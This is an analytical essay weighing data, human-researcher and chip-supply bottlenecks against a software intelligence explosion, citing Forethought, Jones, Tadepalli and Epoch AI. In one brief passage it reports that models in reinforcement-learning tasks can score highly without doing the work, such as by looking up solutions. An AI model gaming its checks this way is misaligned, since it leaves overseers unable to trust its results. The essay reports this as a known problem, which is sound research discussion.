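Language models first learned mainly from web text, which people had written over decades and companies could copy quickly. Companies have now used most of it, and the supply grows only as fast as people write. Companies increasingly want records of people doing their jobs, because a finished spreadsheet doesn't show how an accountant built it. They also want tasks with checkable answers for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. For robotics and much of science, they need results from the physical world.

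A company can speed up most data collection by spending more money, for example to hire more people to write tasks or to record more accountants at work. But it can't speed up data that depends on slow outcomes. Researchers running a five-year clinical trial have to wait five years for the full results, and a bank may learn only years later whether a loan was a good one. Adding more patients or loans would give the company more data, but it wouldn't shorten the wait.

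Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of quantity (more of the same data), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (skills missing from the data). Its author looked for strong bottlenecks of each kind and came to think that they would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

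### Millions of examples for every job

Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person takes in over a lifetime. If models learned jobs from recordings just as inefficiently, AI companies would need millions of examples of every job, and collecting them could take years or decades.

Forethought replies that the explosion would come first. AI systems would become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre, and would then design a learning algorithm with at least human *data efficiency* (also called sample efficiency), meaning that it would need no more data than a person does to learn a skill. If 1,000 people in each occupation captured their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would record about 300 years of experience per occupation.

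Trained models often fail on tasks they were not trained on, so an algorithm developed on digital tasks might also fail on real ones. But learning algorithms usually transfer much better than trained models. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, yet DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. The transformer, the design behind current language models, also works for images, sound and robot control, though researchers developed it for text.

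These examples are good evidence of transfer but not of data efficiency. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself, which was possible only because a computer can simulate a board game perfectly. Forethought admits it is unclear how much the data efficiency of training has improved. It is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people's data efficiency, but expects that some mixture of other methods will, such as synthetic data or learning within a model's working memory. The reply therefore holds if an explosion has already produced a much better learner, but gives little indication of how long automation would take otherwise.

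The 300 years of experience also consist entirely of four-month recordings. Recording a thousand engineers for four months would show every stage of building a bridge, but not how any of the bridges held up after ten years. Old files can fill part of this gap, though they seldom record how people reached their decisions.

### Recording one occupation

Suppose a company wants a million records of insurance adjusters settling claims. If a claim takes two hours, an adjuster settles 4 a day, or 80 in a month of 20 working days. The time it takes to collect the records is

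months = records needed / (adjusters × 80) + fixed delays

A company with 1,000 adjusters and no delays would need 12.5 months to collect 1 million records. If a better algorithm learns as much from a tenth of the data, the company needs only 100,000 records and can collect them in under six weeks.

| Situation | 1 million records | 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 adjusters | 12.5 months | 1.25 months |
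| 100 adjusters | 125 months | 12.5 months |
| 1,000 adjusters, 3 months to agree contracts, 12 months to see which claims end in court | 27.5 months | 16.25 months |

A tenfold gain in data efficiency saves as much time as recording ten times as many people. The gain matters most in small occupations, where there may not be ten times as many people to record. But it does not shorten fixed delays, so in the last row it reduces the wait by only 41 per cent.

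### Companies that keep their data

Employers may refuse to share their records for training, because competitors could use the resulting model. Forethought notes that AI companies attract business customers by promising never to train on their data. It expects this to change once the data becomes valuable enough for an AI company to offer more than the employer could ever earn by keeping it.

Its own example shows how such deals could fail. Three firms that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches earn $1 each. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third firm takes $4 of that because it alone still has something scarce. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they started with, so no pair wants to go first. Even if all three agree to sell, at least one will get $3 or less and would do better by holding out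 for $4.

Forethought puts more trust in exclusive deals, in which the AI company trains a model on one employer's data for that employer's use only. These deals protect the employer but split up the data. If ten insurers with 100 adjusters each sign exclusive deals, each model learns at the speed in the second row of the table. That hardly matters if the algorithm learns as efficiently as a person, but it matters a great deal if the algorithm needs a million records. The author guesses that AI will learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Hospitals, courts and tax offices face less competition and could resist for longer.

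### Data as a by-product of work

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) studies an economy in which data builds up only as people and machines do the work. Data from each task makes machines better at that task, and firms switch from workers to machines once machines are cheaper, so workers help train the machines that replace them.

When tasks are complements, machines eventually take over all of them, contrary to what a bottleneck argument would suggest. The economy can't do without the tasks that machines do poorly, so people keep doing them and collecting the data that machines lack. If tasks can easily replace one another and more data keeps improving the machines, firms may use machines only for a few tasks with plenty of data and leave the rest to people permanently.

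Full automation takes a very long time if the stock of machines is fixed, because the share of tasks that people do falls only as a power of time. For example, if the share were proportional to 1/*t* and people still did 10 per cent of tasks after 10 years, they would do 1 per cent after 100 years and 0.1 per cent after 1,000. Data can also spread between related tasks, so a closely linked core of the economy may automate quickly while the periphery, which gets little useful data from the core, takes longer.

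Yet when Farboodi and colleagues let the economy build more machines, output becomes infinite in finite time, even with complementary tasks and steeply diminishing returns to data. Their model gives no calendar dates, so it doesn't contradict the guess of a year. It also leaves out deliberate collection, which should be much faster than waiting for data to accumulate. But data in the model never goes out of date, while records of insurance work lose value when the law or the software changes.

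### Less data for the same result

Another argument is that AI has improved by training on exponentially more data, and that this growth in data cannot continue. Forethought replies that forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate software progress, which means getting the same capability from less compute and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

The best-known estimate of that progress seems to support this answer. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023:

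prediction error = *E* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of data, and *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants. The study allows the efficiency with which models use *N* and *D* to grow exponentially over time, so that doubling data efficiency reduces the error as much as doubling the data. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Most of the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3 came from larger models and more data, while data efficiency contributed 6.4 per cent and more efficient use of model size 0.8 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as a reason to think that data will not become a bottleneck, because most algorithmic progress improves data efficiency.

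The study's results are too uncertain to support that conclusion. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between algorithms that use data better and data that is itself better. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, lead author Anson Ho calls the split "pretty weak evidence" because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse it.

If training data improved, then past software progress depended on a growing supply of better data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that the data did improve. He points out that the Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes to larger datasets aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. He admits that his evidence is informal and proposes training both old and new designs on both old and new data to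 see where the gains come from.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, compared the effects of better data and better model designs. The experimenters trained small models using combinations of public designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

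The result may not hold for frontier models, which used far more compute than the models tested. The experimenters suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also warn that most of the datasets were drawn from the same web crawl, and that selecting from a fixed stock can bring only limited gains.

### Better examples than people can give

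Companies have kept improving their data by paying experts to produce it. For Project Mercury, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for AI training. Once AI systems surpass the best people, though, companies will have no better human examples to buy. The systems will have to create better data themselves, by thinking for longer or designing harder tasks, and this takes scarce compute.

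Forethought thinks AI systems can keep improving without better human examples to learn from, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. It accepts that progress would slow, but argues that the slowdown would be about the same at every stage beyond human level, since none of those stages would have better human examples. Suppose it would otherwise take four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If every stage takes 50 per cent longer, the two stages take 6 months and 1.5 months, and progress still accelerates.

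The arithmetic is right, and human examples would be missing at every later stage, as Forethought argues, but making good data without them could also get harder from one stage to the next. If data has supplied two-thirds of past gains, losing the human source might reduce the returns to research. Suppose those returns have been 1.2, just above the threshold for acceleration. If each doubling of effort now produced only half as much improvement from data, the returns would fall to 0.8 and progress would slow down. Forethought makes this kind of adjustment for algorithms that work well only with growing training compute, and says it could very plausibly block an explosion.

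*Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could make many of the past improvements in data by trial and error. Epoch AI adds that improving data may depend less on training compute than improving algorithms does. If more of past progress came from data, one argument for a compute bottleneck is weaker, and rapid progress depends more on whether AI systems can make good data themselves.

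Synthetic data has so far worked best when a stronger model already exists. DistilBERT, an early language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities and took about 3 per cent of the compute to train. But imitation doesn't produce a model better than the best teacher. Forethought also reports that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often works less well than a mix of synthetic and human data.

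### Techniques nobody has written about

Current AI systems learned about the transformer from millions of human-written articles, forum answers and programs. When AI systems invent its successor, no such material will exist. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a *paradigm tax*. It expects that the first systems to match human staff at AI research will still learn less efficiently than people, so they could be excellent with old techniques but mediocre with ones they have just invented. A few papers on the new technique would not be enough to teach it to the next model.

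Developers could have AI systems write millions of worked examples, or improve the learning algorithm so that it needs fewer. The author again expects progress to slow but still accelerate, and would be surprised if all the data problems together more than doubled the length of an explosion.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how training data requirements lengthen each stage. If stages of 4 months, 1 month and a week each take 50 per cent longer, they still shrink at the same rate. If each new technique instead requires two extra months to generate examples and train on them, no stage can take less than two months, however capable the systems become. This would be a minimum generation time of the kind Ord describes, and would rule out infinite capability at a finite date. Faster computers could shorten those two months, but could not shorten the wait for results from the physical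 world.

A reader's comment on the article suggests that good research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying, may itself require learning from few examples, because it has to keep up with a changing field. If so, an explosion might not begin until AI systems already learn as efficiently as people, and so could not be relied on to produce that efficiency.

### Practice in simulated workplaces

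Data may matter most before any intelligence explosion starts. Forethought concedes that a shortage could significantly delay the automation of AI research, since code is plentiful but records of good research judgement are rare. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) make the stronger claim that a lack of realistic *environments*, the simulated workplaces used to train models, will soon severely limit reinforcement learning. They compare this to training GPT-4 on all the digital text that existed in 1980, which would have been far too little even with enough chips. Their company, Mechanize, builds such environments, so they have a commercial interest in the claim.

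Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for Epoch AI, and found that progress differs by domain:

- **Mathematics:** tasks are cheap because answers are easy to check, but one founder said that the skills transfer less well to other work.
- **Software:** demand is high and training clearly helps, but passing a set of tests doesn't show that code is well designed.
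- **Office work:** demand is growing quickly for copies of programs such as Slack and Excel, but many of the copies are too buggy to be useful.

The clearest experimental results come from software. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that practice in such environments raised an open model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, from 11 to 39 per cent. The model also solved 35 and 31 per cent of the problems in two monthly sets from another benchmark. But training problems were in short supply. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) found that existing training sets contained at most a few thousand problems from 11 or fewer code repositories, and had often taken hundreds of hours of human work to assemble.

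Physical work is harder to simulate than computer work, because a simulator can train a robot only on what its designers already know how to model. An AI system can practise filing an expense report thousands of times in an afternoon, but it can't learn from a simulation how an untested drug affects patients.

Millidge doubts that experts can cover every human skill this way without enormous cost and delay, but the cost may be manageable. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000 to make, according to Barber and Denain, and Mechanize estimates that training on it takes about $2,400 of compute. At those prices, 10,000 tasks for each of 1,000 occupations would cost $2 billion to $20 billion to make and $24 billion to train on. OpenAI alone was projected to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026.

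Laboratories find it harder to speed up the production of training tasks, or to improve their quality, by spending more money. A model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that a laboratory might discard a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. If AI improved ten times as fast, laboratories would use up their tasks ten times as fast. Models can also get a high score without doing the work, for example by looking up the solution, so each task needs many rounds of checking. Several interviewees said that managing and checking the task writers was harder than finding them.

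The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports that Mechanize co-founder Matthew Barnett expects agents that can do any computer-based job in 10 to 20 years, while his two co-founders expect them in 20 to 30. These forecasts are much longer than Forethought's one year, but Forethought starts counting only after an explosion has produced better learning algorithms.

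## Research work that still needs people

Even if AI systems did most AI research, people would have to do whatever the systems could not, and progress might depend on how quickly they did it. How much this would slow research depends on how much work is left for people and how well additional work by AI systems can substitute for it.

### Better machines and fewer human tasks

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, co-developed the growth model with essential tasks. His 2025 paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies a similar model to individual research fields. He treats research as a set of complementary tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. Machines, which he defines to include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, already do some of these tasks. In the model, a laboratory cannot influence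 wages or prices, and it divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the most progress.

He then asks how much faster research would go if machines got better at their tasks, took over more tasks, or both. In slightly simplified notation, his answer is

speed-up = 1 / [*h*(1 − *s*) + *s* · *g* / *m*^(1 − σ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of research spending that now goes to machines, and *h* is the fraction of today's human tasks that people would still do. The number of machine tasks grows by a factor of *g*, and machines become *m* times as productive at them. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

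In Jones's main example, machines do half of all tasks and account for a third of spending, and σ = 0.5. Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks that people do now, so *h* = 0.5. Machines then do three-quarters of all tasks, so *g* = 1.5. If they also become ten times as productive, the human term in the brackets is 0.33 and the machine term is 0.16, which makes research about 4.1 times as fast. With unlimited machine productivity, the machine term falls to zero and research reaches its maximum speed, 9 times the current rate.

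| Share of today's human tasks that people keep | Machines no better | 10 times better | 100 times better | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| A tenth | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| None | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no ceiling |

The top row is the least intuitive, because making machines infinitely good at their current tasks only slightly more than doubles the speed of research. Removing the machines' part of the work speeds up research by a factor of 1.5. The money saved on machines pays for 50% more people, which adds another factor of 1.5. If better AI improves only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need telescopes or particle accelerators, the maximum speedup falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

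Letting machines do every human task without making them any better also speeds up progress by a factor of only 2.25, so a large speed-up requires machines both to take over more tasks and to get better at them. Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. With σ = 0.5, that requires AI to take over about half of today's human tasks, however brilliant it is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Jones argues that even millions of such geniuses would not make progress ten times as fast if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer.

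Assuming fixed wages makes the ceilings somewhat too high for AI laboratories, because they compete for the same few researchers. Even if a laboratory could hire nobody and its staff moved to the remaining tenth of their tasks, however, the ceiling would fall only from 225 to 150.

The elasticity matters much more. Jones's value of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The contributions were complements in every field, with a median elasticity of about 0.5. This is better evidence about research than estimates from factories, but it measures how far one researcher can make up for another, which may differ from how far abundant analysis by machines can make up for a shortage of good questions.

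In the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), the transcript of an April seminar, Jones also points out that statistical software takes seconds to run a regression that would take a lifetime by hand. As far as he can tell, economics has not sped up to match, though he concedes that nobody knows quite how to measure its progress. He warns about AI test scores as well. An exam adds up the right answers, so 98 per cent is an excellent result, but getting the other 2 per cent wrong can ruin a research project.

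### Cheaper AI labour on the same tasks

Jones takes improvements in AI as given. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI adds the feedback loop in which research leads to better AI. He objects to growth models in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Those models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his own model, AI either can or can't do a task, and running more copies doesn't help with a task it can't do.

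Progress in AI speeds up research in two ways. As AI becomes more capable, it can do a larger share of research tasks. As it becomes more efficient, the same chips produce more work on the tasks it already does, as if there were more AIs doing research.

The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a laboratory with 100 human researchers and an elasticity of 0.5. Each entry is the number of human researchers the laboratory would need to achieve as much without AI.

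| AI labour, in researcher equivalents | AI can do half of the tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 360 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9,000 | 396 | 5,263 | 9,100 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The usual bottleneck is the work that AI can't do. If AI can do half of the tasks, making it ten times as efficient raises output by only 10 per cent, from 360 to 396, because people still do the other half and can't keep up. A shortage of AI labour can also limit progress. A laboratory with 900 researcher equivalents of AI labour gains nothing when AI learns to do 99 per cent of the tasks instead of 90, because it has too little AI labour to cover them all, so people go back to doing some tasks that AI could do.

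Tadepalli's condition for a software intelligence explosion is that both of these ratios exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort]

Each doubling of the research done so far must more than double both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do. If either one less than doubles, growth eventually slows, however much the other increases.

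In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate without limit even though the share of research tasks that only people can do never reaches zero. This seems to contradict Aghion and colleagues, who found that an explosion requires full automation when tasks are complementary. The results differ because machines in Aghion and colleagues' example of continuing automation take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, while in Tadepalli's model they take over tasks faster as AI improves. A sceptic therefore has to show both that some research will always need people and that the amount will shrink slowly.

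### Does the human share shrink fast enough?

Tadepalli estimates both ratios from recent data. AI models have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading laboratories have grown by a factor of about 2.4. The efficiency returns come to 1.07, barely above the threshold.

He measures capability by METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Judging by the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, each doubling then automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. He counts only the 46 per cent of the horizon's growth that he attributes to better software, because an explosion with fixed hardware could not rely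 on the rest. With σ = 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45.

On these figures, people are probably not the bottleneck. When Tadepalli draws each input at random from its plausible range, both ratios exceed 1 in 49 per cent of draws, and efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. He combines four estimates of efficiency growth, which range from 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year, and this input accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. His model also leaves out compute for experiments.

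The high figure for capability depends heavily on the assumption about task length. It implies that the human-only share of research falls by about 92 per cent in a year at the recent pace of software and hardware progress. If people did half of the work today, they would do 4 per cent a year from now. Such a fall is plausible if AI finds long tasks hard simply because they are long, but not if many of them need judgement that AI still lacks.

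### Agents attempt open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents have the judgement such research requires. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables has drifted from what a model was built to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and credits for renting GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

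Both agents failed, and their papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. But the agents did all the engineering with almost no help, debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The agents' decisions were the problem. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within its first 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it was looking for could not work. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were not good enough and pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats rather than starting again.

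Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI is better at recognising bad research than at doing good research, developers could use its verdicts as a training signal to improve its research. But both papers in the experiment deserved rejection, so the results can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

The agents managed days of engineering but went wrong on decisions that an experienced researcher might make in an afternoon. This is evidence against the assumption about task length, but it doesn't refute it, because the original authors had spent months on their papers and the questions may have been beyond the model's time horizon. If agents generally fail this way, a longer time horizon on programming tasks will overstate how much research AI can take over.

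Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they read. The graders had also answered the same questions themselves and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, but they could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in frontier AI research the company had deliberately limited.

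They also concede that laboratories may not need open-ended research of this kind. Agents have already beaten human records at speeding up the training of small language models, a task where a program can score every attempt. If enough progress comes from such work, agents' weak judgement may not slow AI research much.

### More code than people can review

Evidence from ordinary software companies covers far more people, but it concerns programming rather than research. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A *pull request* is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before the company merges it.

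The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after adopting AI tools with how output changed in the same months for developers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Output rose about 12 per cent at first and then kept growing with use.

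Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. A typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, which is the clearest sign in the data of a human limit. The company relied on quick approvals and AI reviewers to handle the rest, and the share of pull requests covered by AI reviewers rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

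The shortage of reviewers slowed individual changes but did not cap the total number merged. Pull requests written by AI took about 20 per cent longer than comparable ones to get from first human review to merging, but the company still merged far more pull requests because it let AI replace part of the human review. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, although this would not reveal subtler defects or code that has become harder to maintain.

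The size of the productivity gain is uncertain. Developers chose when to start using AI, and two alternative methods gave smaller estimates of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The company also placed no limit on spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. The gain was 44 per cent in newer code repositories and only 12 per cent in old ones. That gap may have more to do with how well AI handles old code than with a shortage of reviewers.

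Open-source AI projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for the most automated contributors, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

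Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. If both figures described the same projects, Amdahl's law would imply that coding had taken about 36 per cent of the time needed to produce a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent. The rest of the time may be spent by people testing the code and deciding what to build. But developers may also have used AI to write code they never meant to release. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, which suggests a shortage of demand or good ideas as much as of labour.

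### Figures from the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on their own research, and these figures bear more directly on an intelligence explosion. The companies choose what to measure, and outsiders can't check the results. Anthropic's figures come from *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, and from a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. OpenAI's figure comes from its September announcement of an "automated research intern", as Help Net Security reported it.

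| Company | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | over 80% |
| Anthropic | AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% |
| OpenAI | Successful agent tasks of 4 to 8 hours that still needed human intervention | over half |

One would expect the gap between Anthropic's two figures if AI took over writing code well before it took over deciding what to write. Anthropic also reports no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, so research has not sped up in proportion to the code Claude writes. A human bottleneck would have this effect, but so would a shortage of compute for experiments.

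OpenAI's figure is harder to interpret because it counts interventions, not the time they take. If each six-hour task takes ten minutes of a person's time, one person can supervise 36 agents in turn, and human labour hardly limits the work. But human labour limits the work severely if every intervention requires a senior researcher to rethink the experiment. OpenAI describes its intern as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, while people still set research priorities.

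Some claims have even less evidence behind them. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models does not mention this.

Anthropic's 26 per cent is the most useful of these figures because it comes from an attempt to cover the whole research process. The company divided its work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Tadepalli could not use the index in his calibration because Anthropic published only the totals, but they allow a rough check. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August, so the share led by people fell by about a quarter in six months. Tadepalli's assumptions about task length imply that the human-only share would fall by about 72 per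 cent over the same period. If his formula used Anthropic's slower rate and nothing else changed, the capability returns would drop from 3.45 to about 0.8, and human work would become the tighter limit.

This calculation shows how sensitive his conclusion is but doesn't overturn it. AI may be able to do many tasks that Anthropic doesn't yet let it lead. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Six months is too short to establish a trend, especially for a share that began near zero.

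### Why people are still needed

Companies may still need people because AI can't do a task, or because they don't trust it to do the task unsupervised. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested lacked judgement, a limit that a better model might remove overnight. More staff would not have helped unless people had taken over the decisions, and computing power was not the main problem, since the agents ended with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Code review is mostly a matter of trust, and the company that He and colleagues studied relaxed that limit by accepting less human scrutiny. An AI laboratory could do the same under competitive pressure, at some risk of building on unnoticed mistakes.

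Laboratories' spending can indicate whether people or something else limits research. In the San Francisco seminar, the Fed economist Huiyu Li observed that as machines improve, a growing share of income goes to whatever remains the bottleneck, and Jones agreed. If human researchers were the bottleneck in AI research, salaries should take up a growing share of laboratories' budgets. In Whitfill and Wu's data, compute's share grew instead, which is evidence against people being the tightest limit. But the data end in 2024, before AI agents did much of the work. If agents have since made the rest of research cheap, the share of spending that goes to the remaining human researchers should have begun to rise.

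## Chips, factories and electricity

AI companies already spend more on computing than on anything else. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts chips and computing time at 54 to 62 per cent of total spending at the leading companies with available breakdowns. The factories that make the chips take years to build, and so do the power stations that supply the chips with electricity. Thorstad had such processes in mind when he doubted that hardware production could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

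### Better inputs and more inputs

Thorstad is almost certainly right about efficiency. But a chipmaker can double its output by building a second factory like its first, without becoming any more efficient. AI companies can get the additional computing power they need from better chips or more chips.

Most of the recent growth in computing power has come from higher spending on chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The computation that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, or about 32 per cent growth a year, so spending on chips must have grown about 1.9-fold a year. Over three years at this pace, annual additions would grow almost 16-fold, with spending rising 6.8-fold and computation per dollar 2.3-fold.

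Some of the gains in value will be hard to repeat. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles their speed. Designers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so few bits are left to cut.

### What Moore's law cost

Bostrom and Thorstad both cite Moore's law but draw opposite conclusions from it. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold fall in research productivity, a figure from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). They define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever researchers are improving, divided by the number of researchers. Transistor density grew steadily by about 35 per cent a year, doubling about every two years, while the number of researchers needed to sustain that growth rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor, or about 6.8 per cent a year.

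Because chip density grew at a constant rate, research productivity fell by the same factor as research effort rose. The 18-fold increase in effort from 1971 to 2014 is less discouraging when compared with the gain in density, which doubled more than 21 times, or about three million-fold. Each doubling took about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. Chips were getting steadily harder to improve, but the industry could afford the extra effort, and progress did not slow.

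The same figures count against a sudden explosion in hardware. To make 43 years of progress in a little over four, the industry would have needed ten times as many researchers at every stage, even with no duplicated work, and their number would have had to double every year. Automated researchers could perhaps multiply that fast, but extra copies of an AI system do not provide laboratories and equipment. Bloom and colleagues' count of "effective" researchers includes both, because they calculate it by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

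A small buyer can also get more of an input more easily than a large one. Semiconductor companies could draw people and money from a much larger economy. For the American economy as a whole, by contrast, Bloom and colleagues find that research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while research productivity fell 41-fold, so productivity growth fell by nearly half. AI companies have so far been able to draw on a much larger economy too, but they are now large enough to strain their suppliers.

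### From wafers to power stations

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of *high-bandwidth memory*, which quickly supply them with data. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading logic dies. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the memory. TSMC joins the parts in a step called *advanced packaging*. The finished chips need a data centre, a grid connection and enough generating capacity.

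Once designers have fixed a chip's layout, manufacturers can't make up for missing memory with extra logic dies. The elasticity of substitution between the parts is close to zero, so the scarcest part limits production. Thorstad's premise that one slow component slows the whole process fits this supply chain much better than it fits software.

Companies face longer delays as they grow. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long each kind of expansion takes and how much a laboratory would be investing in compute by the time it needed that expansion.

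| What the laboratory needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

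Epoch concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch expects longer lead times to postpone this to about 2035. An extra year per tenfold increase would by itself add only about two years to this 67-fold expansion. Epoch's delay is longer because it assumes that the waits add up, with investors funding each stage only after they see what the last one earns.

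The slowdown had not yet appeared in the leading companies' spending a year later. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects its findings, reported in November 2026 that compute spending was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. Higher prices for computing power may account for part of the growth.

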